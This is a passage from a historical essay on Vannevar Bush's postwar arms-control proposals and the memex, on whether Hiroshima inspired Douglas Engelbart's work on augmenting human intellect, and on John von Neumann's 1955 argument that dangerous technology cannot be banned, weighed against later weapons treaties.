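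Bush returned to the subject in September 1944. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had just agreed to keep the bomb secret and to continue developing it together after the war, but Roosevelt had not shown his advisers the agreement. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) records that the White House called Bush in on 22 September without telling him what the meeting was about. Three days later he told the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, that he was "much disturbed". In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), he complained that Roosevelt seemed to have thought the matter "only part way through".

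James Conant, who received that memorandum, was a chemist, the president of Harvard and Bush's closest colleague in war research. At the end of September he and Bush sent Stimson a plan. They argued that an Anglo-American monopoly on the bomb would not last, because the Soviet Union could build one in three or four years. They also argued that trying to keep the secret would push the Soviets to work harder and might end in a catastrophic war. They proposed that all countries exchange scientific information freely under an international organisation, whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory, factory or military site in the world.

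Their forecast was a little early, since the first Soviet test came almost five years later. It was still much better than that of General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, who expected the Soviets to need twenty years. Neither Bush nor Stimson passed the plan on to Roosevelt, but some of it survived in the advice Stimson gave President Truman in June 1945, which included publishing atomic research and setting up an international committee with full powers of inspection.

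Because the bomb was secret, Bush looked for a related danger that he could discuss more openly, and chose biological warfare. *Biological Warfare* (Wellerstein, 2012) reproduces much of a letter that Bush sent to Conant on 24 October 1944. In it, Bush suggested an international organisation that would collect public health information and hold regular conferences on epidemics. He thought that if biologists everywhere were in constant contact, there was "a fair chance" that they would notice a country secretly developing germ weapons. He told Conant that he was thinking of "an entering wedge", meaning a way to approach control of the bomb.

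Wellerstein finds this optimistic, since "an invitation to a conference is not a verification mechanism". A government could run a secret programme and send other scientists to the conferences, or send the weapons scientists and have them lie. The objection works well against the biological plan but less well against the September plan for the bomb, which gave inspectors a right of entry, though it still depended on Stalin letting them in.

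In *Modern Arms and Free Men* (1949), Bush warned the public against panic. He rejected both the claim that atomic bombs had changed nothing and the claim that any new war would immediately destroy the main cities on both sides. According to Classics of Strategy and Diplomacy, he thought people paid too much attention to the bomb's power and too little to the difficulty of getting it past defenders who could shoot down bombers. He wanted careful analysis and a partnership between scientists and military officers under democratic control. His argument about bombers became much weaker once a single aircraft could carry a hydrogen bomb.

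In 1952 Bush and Oppenheimer urged the Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, to delay the first hydrogen bomb test, but the United States went ahead in November. The Department of State's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list both men at a meeting on 6 May, alongside Allen Dulles of the CIA.

Two years later, the government held hearings on whether Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance, and his part in this request was one of the accusations against him. Bush testified on 23 April 1954 that Oppenheimer was "being pilloried because he had strong opinions" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002). He told the board that the test had ended the chance of the only agreement with the Soviets he then thought possible, a mutual promise not to test such weapons. The agreement would not have required inspectors, because each side would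 quickly have detected a violation by the other. It was far more modest than the worldwide inspection he had wanted in 1944.

There was also a technical case for waiting. An article republished by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that fallout from the American test may well have given Soviet scientists the essential secret of the design, which was that the fuel burned under strong compression. If so, the test helped the Soviets develop the same weapon.

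### Did he ever connect the two?

Bush came closest to connecting tools for thinking with arms control in the autumn of 1944. In October he told Conant that a free flow of scientific knowledge would make secret weapons less likely. Thirteen days later, on 6 November, he wrote to Edward Weeks, the editor of the *Atlantic*. The lines Barnet quotes from that letter are about the similarity between brain cells and electrical relays.

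Both proposals would help scientists learn from one another's work, but they address different problems. Bush wanted open exchange between countries so that no government could hide a weapons programme, and a desk full of published papers would not reveal a secret laboratory. He designed the memex for a person who already has the documents but cannot find the right one. A treaty would not solve that problem, and it would not have rescued Mendel's paper from obscurity.

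Bush did not mention the bomb in July 1945 because it was still secret. That was no longer true by 10 September, when, according to History of Information, *Life* magazine printed a shorter, illustrated version of the essay. Micro-Histories' *Memory expanded* reproduces the text, which somebody had updated for the end of the war by changing "Now, as peace approaches, one asks" to "Now one asks". It still did not mention the bomb, five weeks after Hiroshima. Little can be concluded from this omission, because the magazine's editors may have made the cuts, and their own summary box presented the essay as a list of gadgets.

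The case for the memex as a remedy for destructive science therefore depends on how the essay was framed. An unsigned summary, also titled *As We May Think*, makes the case strongly, saying that Bush was worried that science was moving towards destruction and believed that the memex "would help fix these problems". Readers could easily get this impression from the *Atlantic*, where an editor's note said that scientists' first objective after the war should be to perfect the new machines, which the editor, not Bush, called "pacific instruments".

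Bush's own ending is more ambiguous. Science, he wrote, had given people "cruel weapons" and might yet allow them to grow wise from the experience of the whole human race. They might perish before they learned how, but this would be "a singularly unfortunate stage" at which to stop or to lose hope. Taken literally, the danger is that war will cut this learning short, and Bush does not say that the learning will prevent war. He hints that it might help in an earlier sentence, where he writes that man's spirit should "presumably" benefit if he could "better review his shady past" and analyse his present problems more objectively. The *Life* version omits that sentence, so its readers, who may have included Douglas Engelbart in the Philippines, saw even less to connect the two.

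Buckland and Barnet, by contrast, treat the memex as a product of the 1930s, when Bush was building microfilm machines and worrying about the flood of publications. This fits the dates and the body of the essay, which is almost entirely about cameras, indexes and film. The war may still have influenced the essay in a way unrelated to fear. Bunk's *The Atlantic Writers Project* suggests that Bush was generalising a lesson from his wartime job, that organisations which share information invent things faster. He might well have believed this more strongly by 1945, but he cannot have learned it from the war in time for the 1939 draft.

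Bush kept writing about the memex for another quarter of a century. In 1970, when both superpowers had thousands of nuclear weapons, he still argued in his memoir, *Pieces of the Action*, that progress in handling information was "essential if the nation is to be strong".

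## Did Hiroshima lead Douglas Engelbart to his life's work?

At a conference in San Francisco in 1968, Douglas Engelbart and his team demonstrated a computer system with a mouse, word processing, shared documents and links between texts. He had been working towards it since 1951, and he hoped such systems would help humanity cope with its hardest problems. Engelbart said that he began looking for a purpose in December 1950, just after he got engaged, and in several accounts of his reasons he did not mention the atomic bomb. In a familiar version of his life, the idea came to him in 1945 as he thought about Hiroshima, but the main support for this is one sentence that a writer published forty years later.

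### The hut on Leyte

According to Howard Rheingold's *Tools for Thought* (1985), Engelbart was a twenty-year-old Navy radar technician in the Philippines when he found Bush's essay on the memex in a Red Cross library, just after Japan's surrender. The news of Hiroshima was still fresh, and he wondered whether the inventiveness that had produced nuclear bombs might prevent such destruction in the future.

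Rheingold quotes Engelbart about the hut, the bamboo and the books, but the sentence about Hiroshima is in Rheingold's own words. He may have been paraphrasing something Engelbart told him, or imagining what a thoughtful sailor would have felt. He also makes a small error about the setting, describing Engelbart as waiting for a ship home when Engelbart had only just arrived and stayed for about a year.

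In *Douglas Engelbart, Interview 1* (Lowood and Adams, 1986), Engelbart recalled that his ship was leaving San Francisco when the loudspeaker announced Japan's surrender. The men on deck, who had been dreading kamikaze attacks, shouted for the ship to turn round. It took 38 days to reach the island of Samar, where he waited one to three weeks before moving on to Leyte. He thought he had read Bush's essay there in early September, probably in *Life*, but by his own count he cannot have reached Leyte much before the end of the month. The later date fits better with *Life*'s issue of 10 September and means he read the essay at least seven weeks after Hiroshima.

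Engelbart remembered being "thrilled" by the idea of helping people work and think this way. Lowood asked whether he had already been looking for the answer to some problem. Engelbart replied that he was still a "naive drifter" who was soaking things up. He was also reading William James and writing unfamiliar words on vocabulary cards.

For five years after Hiroshima, Engelbart did nothing to suggest that it had given him a mission. He went back to college in Oregon and specialised in electric power, because he already knew a fair amount about electronics and wanted a balance. He doubted he would have chosen power if he had had a great purpose in mind. In his final year he gave his class a short talk about an early computer, but it did not occur to him that computers might be his career. From 1948 he worked at the Ames aeronautical laboratory in California, where he helped build and maintain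 electrical equipment for wind tunnels.

### The decision

On a Monday in December 1950, two days after he got engaged, Engelbart was driving to work and could think of nothing there to look forward to. He realised that he had no goals beyond a steady job and a marriage. He was 25, and this embarrassed him. He decided to look for the career that would do the most good for mankind, provided it paid enough to live on.

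Engelbart spent the next two or three months comparing what he called crusades. He had read, for example, about campaigns that wiped out malaria in a region, after which the population grew so fast that people wore out the soil and began to starve again. So he had to consider both the chance that a crusade would reach its goal and the chance that reaching it would do the good he expected. Neither seemed high. A crusade also needed money, recruits and managers, but had no product to sell.

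He then noticed that he kept meeting the same obstacle. The world's problems were becoming too complex, and people had less and less time to solve them. He reasoned that improving people's ability to deal with such problems would help every other crusade as well. Within about an hour, by his account, he was picturing himself at a large screen on which a computer arranged symbols for him. He soon imagined colleagues in other rooms, working at screens connected to the same computer.

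The atomic bomb plays no part in this account. Engelbart almost certainly knew about the nuclear arms race, since the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb sixteen months earlier, but when he explained what had worried him, he talked about disease, population and farmland.

### Did he mention the bomb elsewhere?

The earliest account of Engelbart's motives considered here is a letter he wrote to Bush on 24 May 1962, asking permission to quote the essay. In *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness*, Engelbart (1962) wrote that the essay had "probably influenced me quite basically". He had come across it again about three years earlier and was startled by how closely his aims matched Bush's. But he dated those aims to 1951, when he "got fed up with my goalless role". He was asking Bush for a favour and so had good reason to credit the essay generously, yet he wrote only "probably".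 He did not mention Hiroshima, though Bush had helped to start the bomb project.

According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *The MIT/Brown Vannevar Bush Symposium*, Bush's essay made a big impression on Engelbart in 1945 but did not appear in his work until around 1959 or 1960. Engelbart similarly told Landau and Clegg (2009), in *The Engelbart Hypothesis*, that he saw how Bush's ideas fitted his own only after he had committed himself. But Rheingold's chapter quotes him describing his first sketches and mentioning "a system like the one Vannevar Bush had suggested", which is slight evidence of an earlier influence. He may have remembered the memex at the time or added the comparison in hindsight. Either way, the quotation is evidence that Bush's machine influenced him, but it has no bearing on whether the bomb did.

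His other accounts of the decision leave the bomb out too. In *Workstation History and the Augmented Knowledge Workshop*, Engelbart (1986) described three "flashes", the first being that mankind's problems were outgrowing its ability to cope, and added in brackets, "We are in trouble." He came closest to the language of catastrophic risk in *Interview with Douglas Engelbart* (Eklund, 1994), where he recalled concluding that the trend could only mean "a higher and higher probability of global disaster" if nobody did anything. That phrase could cover nuclear war but could just as well cover famine, and he was recalling a decision made more than forty years earlier.

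Engelbart's biographer Thierry Bardini tells a more dramatic story in an essay printed in Landau and Clegg's book. He writes that Engelbart "had seen the mushroom clouds" and wanted a safeguard against another war. Engelbart could only have seen them in pictures, because he had not yet sailed for the Pacific when the bombs fell. Bardini acknowledges that he may be "reconstructing" the story, and his version is best treated as an inference.

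Engelbart also had a chance to work on missiles in the mid-1950s, when he was approached by recruiters from RAND, a research organisation that worked for what he called "the missile business". He turned them down because so many engineers were already going into missiles that he thought the field did not need another. He does not seem to have raised any moral objection.

Even if Engelbart thought about Hiroshima in the hut in 1945, he did not act on the thought. It is a poor explanation for a decision he made more than five years later, especially since he explained that decision several times without mentioning Hiroshima. The evidence doesn't rule out that he had the thought, because he gave other interviews and Rheingold may well have been reporting a real conversation.

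### Complexity times urgency

Engelbart's argument started from two quantities. Problems were becoming more complex, and at an increasing rate. They were also becoming more urgent, so people had less time to solve them. If someone invented a measure for each, he suggested, the two could be multiplied:

difficulty of a problem = complexity × urgency

Engelbart believed that humanity's problems were becoming more difficult faster than people were getting better at solving them, so the best thing to work on was the ability to solve problems. If a problem became twice as complex and twice as urgent, for example, it would be four times as difficult, and people who had become only twice as good at solving problems would have fallen behind. Making people better at solving problems would help them not only to cure a disease but also to improve the food supply and deal with the cure's side effects.

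The last step is the most persuasive. In his main report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) called problem-solving ability possibly the most important resource a society has, because a society needs it to develop all its other resources. The claim that problems are getting harder faster than people are getting better at solving them is much weaker. He measured neither trend, and near the start he simply asserted that the complexity of man's problems was growing faster than population and output.

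Even if Engelbart was right about the trend, people can also respond by simplifying a problem or giving themselves more time, rather than by building better tools. A treaty that slowed an arms race, for example, would reduce the urgency without making anyone better at thinking. Engelbart had a personal reason to prefer a technical answer, since he was an engineer who did not want to start again in economics or sociology at nearly 26. This helps explain why he found his answer so quickly, though it does not make the answer wrong.

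### What he meant by augmentation

It took Engelbart more than a decade to write the idea down properly. He earned a doctorate at Berkeley, where professors had no interest in interactive computers, and then started a company to make electronic components. In *Douglas Engelbart, Interview 2* (Adams and Lowood, 1987), he said he gave the company up in 1957 because running it would have left him no time for his real goal, and the conflict was keeping him awake at night. He joined the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation. When he mentioned his idea to an interviewer there, the man advised him to keep quiet about it because it sounded crazy.

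*Augmenting Human Intellect* is dated October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis. By "augmenting" Engelbart meant increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find a solution. He did not think this required greater native intelligence. People already solve problems that their unaided brains could not handle, and he sorted the means they use into four groups:

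- **Artifacts** are physical objects, including those for handling symbols, such as pencils and computers.
- **Language** covers the concepts into which people divide the world and the symbols they attach to them.
- **Methodology** is the set of procedures and strategies people use to organise their work.
- **Training** gives them the skill to use the other three.

Engelbart wanted to redesign all four together, because a change in one makes new changes possible in the others. His example was a writing machine that looks like an electric typewriter but prints a hidden code with each character. When the writer passes a pen-like reader over a line she has already typed, the machine retypes it wherever she wants.

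At first this only saves some copying. But a writer who can rearrange old passages in minutes no longer needs to plan the whole text before she begins. She can put down her thoughts in any order, look at the result and quickly assemble a better draft. She can then keep files of useful passages and draw on them as she works, which would have been too much trouble before. Those files let her take on more complicated arguments. Most of the gain comes from the new method of writing she builds around the machine, rather than from the machine itself.

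He also tried the reverse experiment by tying a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower and less precise, anyone who hurried had to write larger, and copying a passage twice tired the hand. Engelbart argued that a civilisation with no better pencil would have kept its records differently, that fewer people would have attempted long calculations or careful written arguments, and that in time even its concepts would have been different. The experiment shows that a bad tool holds people back, but not how far a better tool would take them or whether people who write faster make wiser decisions.

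The report's most impressive figures come from a fictional demonstration. Its guide, Joe, says that three people working together at linked screens are perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people working together without the screens. Engelbart openly acknowledged that the demonstration was fictional and asked for money to find out whether such gains were real.

If Engelbart had been worried mainly about the bomb, this report would have been a good place to say so. He reprinted several pages of Bush's essay, including the warning that man might "perish in conflict", but then discussed only the memex and what its trails could do. At the end he noted that society was spending "great sums" on nuclear power and asked why it should not also spend money on "neural power". In the programme he enclosed with his letter to Bush, he compared his project's importance to that of harnessing thermonuclear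 power, exploring space or conquering cancer. In these passages he used nuclear energy as a measure of ambition and expense, and showed no fear of it.

### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

Other people were working on similar ideas. In his programme, Engelbart cites Bush, a 1960 paper by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, and a 1958 article in which I. J. Good asked how much science a person could have at their fingertips. The closest in name was "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", which the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. Ashby reasoned that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from many candidates. A machine that could select better than its designer would therefore amplify the designer's intelligence, as an engine amplifies the strength of the person who controls it.

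People joked to Engelbart that he was trying to build an intelligence amplifier. He disliked the term at first, because he wanted to match existing human intelligence better to its problems and did not expect to make anyone more intelligent. He changed his mind after considering how a computer can do something clever when none of its simplest parts is clever. He concluded that the intelligence must lie in how the parts are organised. The same could be true of a person with good tools and methods, since the combination can do more even though the person's brain is unchanged. Ashby's amplifier was a machine, while Engelbart's was everything that a culture adds to a brain. He remarked that in this sense people had been developing "artificial intelligence" for centuries.

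Engelbart had a chance to work on artificial intelligence instead. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first artificial intelligence programs, wanted to build a large, fast computer for their work and thought he might design it. They told him the machine would be so smart that it would make almost anything else he wanted to do with computers unnecessary. He told them he did not believe this. He thought there would be other things to do with computers however smart the machine became, and nobody else he knew was preparing for them.

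### Tools that improve the tools

Engelbart proposed to start by augmenting computer programmers, partly because their work is easy to test by checking whether a program runs. The more important reason for him was that his own researchers would spend much of their time programming, so anything they invented for programmers would immediately speed up their research.

Engelbart suggested giving four to six people a computer with a display and telling them to get better at the programming their own research required. They would start with simple tools for writing and editing text on the screen, use these to build aids for planning and finding errors, and then use those aids to build something more ambitious. He thought the team would notice if the tools worked, so he did not want careful experiments at this stage. If nobody could see an obvious gain after a year or so, the team would turn to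 a more scientific approach. Later, one group, which he described as lifting itself "by the bootstraps", would go on making tools for the researchers while another adapted the best tools for people outside.

This approach is attractive because gains can compound. If each round of tools made the team 10 per cent faster, for instance, the team would be almost twice as fast after seven rounds. That requires later rounds to help as much as earlier ones, and Engelbart had no way of knowing in 1962 whether they would. People also have to learn each new tool before it helps them, which is why he included training among the four means.

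### What the war did supply

The war gave Engelbart much of what he needed to pursue his life's work, though it does not seem to have given him the purpose itself. He did not see a working computer until about 1953, after he had made his decision. But he had maintained radar sets, so he knew that electronic circuits could draw shapes on a screen and respond when an operator turned a knob. He reasoned that if a computer could print its results on paper, it could also put them on a screen. He told Lowood and Adams that the radar training was "very critical" to how quickly he pictured this. The training had also impressed him with the speed of electronics. Just after the war, he wrote to his brother that almost as much happened in a radar set every sixtieth of a second as in a factory all day.

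The GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education, helped support Engelbart at Berkeley and let him give up a job to concentrate on his studies. He had chosen Berkeley because it was building a computer with Navy money, while Stanford had no such project. Even SRI's buildings were left over from the war. The government had built them as a hospital for the casualties it expected from an invasion of Japan.

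The Cold War military funded Engelbart's own research. He later remembered his first Air Force grant as starting by 1959, but according to a note in the 1962 programme, the Air Force's help began in March 1961. He said it paid for half of his time. From 1963 he also had support from ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. He had counted on something like this in 1951, when he judged that the armed forces and business wanted computers so badly that someone was bound to improve them.

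### Who else gets the tools?

Engelbart worried that a crusade might succeed and still have side effects bad enough to make him regret it. The same worry applies to his own crusade, because a tool that helps people with complex problems will help those who design weapons as well as those who try to prevent wars. His 1962 programme lists cryptographers among the specialists his team might help after programmers, and his report includes both diplomats and physical scientists among the people to be helped.

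If everyone became twice as good at solving problems, it would probably help with soil erosion, because no one is trying to make erosion worse. But in an arms race, when one side uses its new ability to build a better missile, the other side's problem becomes harder, and both may end up with more destructive weapons and no more security than before.

Weapon designers might even benefit first. Engelbart looked for early test problems that involved limited information and little contact with the outside world. These requirements are sensible for an experiment, but warhead calculations meet them far better than negotiations between governments do.

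There are also reasons to think the tools would reduce the danger. Weapon designers already had some of the best computers, as Los Alamos had been using electronic machines since 1945, so giving similar help to diplomats and planners might narrow the gap between them. Neither side wants a nuclear war that destroys both, so in a crisis each gains if the other understands the situation better. Some disasters are also mistakes, and better tools might have helped the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb notice that they had misjudged the lithium in its fuel, though the same tools would have helped them design bigger bombs.

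Engelbart wrote that by the time the new techniques existed, the most critical problem of all might be to get people to accept them and apply them to society's most critical problems. His worry that too few people would use the tools covers only part of the difficulty, because the problem with weapons is that the wrong people will use them effectively.

Engelbart gave good reason to expect that better tools would make people more capable. To show that they would also make people safer, he would have needed to add that the tools help those who prevent disasters more than those who cause them. This is easy to overlook when thinking about malaria and soil erosion, because those problems involve no human opponent who could use the same tools. Someone who had started from Hiroshima would probably have noticed it sooner.

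## Why did von Neumann think dangerous technology could not be banned?

Engelbart gave little thought to what weapon designers might do with his tools. Seven years earlier, von Neumann had made that problem central to his essay "Can We Survive Technology?" He argued that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related for anyone to ban only the harmful ones, so humanity would have to rely on good judgement instead. He was right that useful knowledge is hard to separate from harmful knowledge. But governments have since restrained several kinds of weapon without separating the two, and without the world authority he thought a ban would need.

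*Fortune* magazine published the essay in June 1955. According to *The Prophet of the Atomic Age* (Ellenberg, 2025), it was part of a mostly cheerful series on "The Fabulous Future", in which Adlai Stevenson, Chief Justice Earl Warren and others imagined the America of 1980. In its note on von Neumann (1955), the magazine credited him with "constructive pessimism". By then he was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran the American nuclear weapons programme.

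### The argument

Von Neumann did not number his steps, but they run roughly as follows.

1. Since the eighteenth century, industry has made energy, control and communication cheaper and faster. Human habits and reaction times hardly change, so people have mostly used the extra speed to work over larger areas, not to finish the same tasks sooner.
2. While there was room to expand, this growth absorbed the tensions that new technology created. Now the largest operations are approaching the size of the Earth, and there is no more room.
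3. Countries have become too small for the weapons they face. Soon they will be as unstable in war as a nation the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.
4. The danger lies in technical power itself and not in any one invention, because whatever gives people more control over nature can also serve destruction.
5. Banning particular techniques will not work, since nobody can separate the harmful ones from the useful ones or enforce the ban.
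6. Abolishing war would be a much better solution, but the revulsion that followed the First World War did not survive a serious crisis twenty years later.
7. What remains is "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

Von Neumann gave several reasons for the fifth step. One was that the sciences depend on one another so much that stopping one branch for good would eventually mean stopping them all. Another was the record of military secrecy, which he knew well. Officials had worked hard to keep "classified" research separate from open research, and he thought they succeeded for perhaps half a decade at a time, much less time than a ban would have to last. His estimate roughly fits the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union tested four years after Hiroshima.

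A ban would also reward cheating, because a country that secretly kept the forbidden technique would have it to itself. Someone would therefore have to enforce the ban everywhere. But if countries were willing to obey an authority that powerful, he argued, they would already have resolved the conflicts that made the technology dangerous. His last and, he thought, most important reason was that prohibiting invention went against the whole spirit of the industrial age. People would accept a ban only after the disasters they feared had happened. Even the places that suffered most in the recent war had quickly gone back to industrial life.

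Von Neumann traced parts of the crisis back to 1914 and did not think the bomb had caused it. He wrote that after 1945 better aircraft and communications alone might have made any country too small to defend, and that nuclear weapons "merely" completed the trend.

### Was the world running out of room?

Climate control takes up more of the essay than nuclear war does. Von Neumann thought that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. Dust from the Krakatoa eruption of 1883 stayed in the stratosphere for about three years. He estimated that if it had stayed for fifteen, it might have cooled the world by six degrees, and the last ice age was only fifteen degrees colder than the present. He concluded that within a few decades people would probably be able to change the climate deliberately, for instance by spreading a very thin coloured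 layer on polar ice to melt it. He expected this to cost about as much as building a railway system.

No government could change the climate only within its own borders. Rising seas would affect every coast, and measures in the Arctic might change the weather much further south. Von Neumann thought that climate control would make countries more dependent on one another than the threat of war had, and that the same knowledge would allow "forms of climatic warfare as yet unimagined".

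Several of these forecasts were wrong. Nobody has gained that sort of control over the weather, and energy has not become free, which he suggested might happen "a few decades hence". But his argument requires only that some technologies affect the whole planet, as nuclear weapons and those that emit carbon dioxide do.

His historical argument is weaker. Industrial countries usually expanded into places where people already lived, and those people would not have agreed that expansion relieved the world's tensions. Expansion also did not prevent large wars in Europe. He described the world as both "undersized and underorganized", but its organization can be improved. Towards the end he accepted that "suitable new political forms" would be necessary, but he did not describe any.

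### Can anyone separate the lions from the lambs?

Good evidence supports von Neumann's claim that useful and harmful techniques "lie everywhere so close together". A nuclear reactor produces both electricity and plutonium, and he noted that most reactor work up to then had been for plutonium. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

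However, a ban can hold even after a secret is lost, because a rival who knows how to build a forbidden weapon still has to build it, which usually takes money, factories and people who might talk. Von Neumann's half a decade is a fair estimate of how long knowledge stays secret, but weapons can spread much more slowly. The basic principles of the atomic bomb have been public since 1945, yet eighty years later only nine countries had nuclear weapons.

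Whether a ban is possible also depends on what it covers. Von Neumann called nuclear weapons "extreme members of a genus" that includes useful ways of releasing energy, and inferred that nobody could suppress the weapons without suppressing the useful technologies too. But a government can outlaw machine guns without outlawing metalwork. There will be borderline cases, but a ban can work despite some of them.

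His argument about a world authority assumes that only near-perfect enforcement would work. Two rivals might each prefer mutual restraint to an arms race, and keep to an agreement as long as each could see what the other was doing. Bush had hoped for such an agreement on hydrogen bomb tests in 1952. Such an agreement could also reduce mistrust, so it might help solve the political problem rather than having to wait until that problem was solved.

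### What later treaties did

Von Neumann died in February 1957, before any of the main treaties on nuclear weapons. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could detect such tests from a distance, and the agreement did not require a world government. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development, because all three could keep testing underground.

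The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 comes closest to the case he had in mind. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory may both grow anthrax, so the treaty forbids keeping microbes only in kinds and quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. This rule separates peaceful from military work on paper, but somebody still has to find out what a laboratory is for, and the treaty created no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, the kind of cheating von Neumann had predicted. In 1979, anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than sixty people.

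The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors, who can visit commercial factories as well as military sites. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol to make ink, for example, but one chemical step turns it into mustard gas. Member states therefore must declare what they do with such chemicals, but can keep using them. By 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. Syria used chemical weapons even after it joined in 2013, but most countries that once had these weapons no longer do.

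Governments even banned climatic warfare. A 1977 convention prohibits hostile use of techniques that would change the environment on a large scale, and expressly allows peaceful uses.

All of these agreements restrict weapons, tests or purposes, and leave the underlying science alone. They are compatible with von Neumann's claim that nobody can divide the science, but they undermine his conclusion that selective bans are a "pseudosolution". He could have replied that governments mostly gave up weapons they did not much want. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear ones and thought germs had little military use. No country could yet steer a hurricane, so governments gave up nothing by promising not to. The countries with the largest nuclear arsenals have kept them, which is the case that worried him most.

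### Small decisions and fast machines

Von Neumann's remedy depended on a long series of right decisions, yet he wrote that most first guesses about the effects of new technology are wrong. Even if each decision had a 99 per cent chance of being correct, the chance of getting a hundred in a row right would be about 37 per cent. This is a serious problem if one mistake could start a nuclear war, though it matters less when people can correct their mistakes, which is usually easier with small decisions than with large ones.

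Von Neumann found hope in the fact that the human species "has been subjected to similar tests before" and had always come through. This fits poorly with the start of his essay. If humanity's safety used to depend on having room to expand, it passed its earlier tests under conditions that no longer hold. Past survival is also weak evidence because any species able to look back on such tests must have survived them.

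His remedy of day-to-day judgement also assumes there is time to decide, and an attack that is over in an hour leaves little. In "Defense in Atomic War", his short text from the same period, von Neumann wrote that having an answer to each of an enemy's fifty possible tricks would not be enough, because the defenders would need to counter them "almost at the very instant they occur". In the *Fortune* essay he likewise feared that a minor invention or feint could decide a nuclear war before anyone had time to devise a countermeasure.

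"Defense in Atomic War" also contains a possible solution. Von Neumann estimated that the total capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, which he described as thousandfold growth over ten years. In one case he knew of, capacity had grown three or four thousandfold since 1946. The machines were first used to calculate firing tables for ordinary guns, and engineers now needed them for the much harder job of guiding missiles. If human reaction times are fixed and computers double in capacity every year, giving the machines more of the work of defence is a natural step.

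Automation is one of the four main examples in von Neumann's *Fortune* essay, alongside cheap energy, better communications and climate control. He described machines with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes that made only a few errors a day or week, and expected them to run factories and help with economic planning. He did not name intelligent machines as a danger, and his candidate for something "even more awful" than nuclear war was climate control. He did not look to computers to save anyone either, and ended the essay with three human qualities: "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

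He had thought about more ambitious machines. Blair (1957), in the *Life* magazine obituary *Passing of a Great Mind*, wrote that von Neumann spent his last working months comparing brains and computers. He saw no reason in principle why a machine could not perform most functions of the brain and even build copies of itself. Blair presents this as a scientific hope. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, a review of Ananyo Bhattacharya's biography of von Neumann, credits him with the term "singularity" for a point beyond which nobody could predict the effects of technology. The credit rests on a conversation about technological progress in general, which Ulam recalled after von Neumann's death.

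Dyson (2012), in *Turing's Cathedral*, goes much further, claiming that only "the collective intelligence of computers" could save people from the weapons that computers had helped them invent. Von Neumann did not make this connection in 1955.

### What Klára remembered

His wife Klára's account suggests that he was more afraid of computers than he admitted in print. The writer Konstantin Kakaes writes that von Neumann woke one night in early 1945 and told her that he and his colleagues were creating "a monster whose influence is going to change history", if any history was left. He added that it would be impossible not to see the work through. According to Klára, the computers scared him most.

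Spinney (2021), in *John von Neumann, not the coldest of cold warriors*, describes what seems to be the same conversation. In her version, an exhausted von Neumann predicted that because of the new "energy source", every country would both hate and want its scientists more than anyone else. He then told Klára that the computer would one day be even more important, and potentially more dangerous.

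Spinney places von Neumann at Los Alamos when he said this. But Klára first went there at Christmas 1945, according to *Women Needed* (2022), a Lost Women of Science podcast episode based on her letters and memoir. If he woke her in early 1945, they must have been somewhere else.

This account comes entirely from a memoir that Klára wrote after his death, more than ten years after the conversation. By then she had programmed some of the first electronic computers and knew how important they had become, which may have affected what she remembered. But she was very close to him, and her story is not so flattering that it seems invented. It is reasonable to believe that he was frightened in 1945. It is less certain that he ranked computers above bombs, since that depends on how accurately she remembered one night's talk.

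The letter von Neumann wrote to Klára three days after the Trinity test has a very different tone. He told her that he had been away for 36 hours but had "slept it off – life is exciting". He was not allowed to describe his work in letters, so he could hardly have written about monsters. Still, this letter is the only evidence from 1945 itself, and it shows him enjoying himself.

Bhattacharya says in the podcast that von Neumann was convinced the world would be blown up within a decade of the war. If so, he had become more cautious about predicting war by the end of that decade, when he called it "presumptuous" in the *Fortune* essay to give a firm answer on whether war would come before 1980.

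### Bombs and missiles

Von Neumann worked on weapons despite these fears. Blair reports that when American scientists were arguing in late 1949 about whether to build a hydrogen bomb, von Neumann reduced the question to "when do we start calculating?" and went to Los Alamos to help plan the thermonuclear calculations.

He then worked on the missiles that would carry it. In 1953 the Air Force set up the Teapot committee under him to review its missile projects. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner* (1986), Wiesner, an engineer on the committee, recalled von Neumann's belief that a hydrogen bomb could be far smaller than other people thought. A lighter bomb needs a smaller rocket, so this made long-range missiles much more practical. President Eisenhower appointed von Neumann to the Atomic Energy Commission in October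 1954, and the Air Force insisted that he also keep chairing its missile panel.

When von Neumann wrote in 1955 that nuclear attacks left no time for defence, he was helping to build a weapon that would cut the warning time from hours to about half an hour.

### Did he want to attack the Soviet Union first?

Von Neumann's best-known remark on nuclear strategy is about preventive war, which means attacking a rival before it becomes strong enough to attack. In 1950 he is supposed to have said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" and then asked why anyone would wait until five o'clock when they could do it at one.

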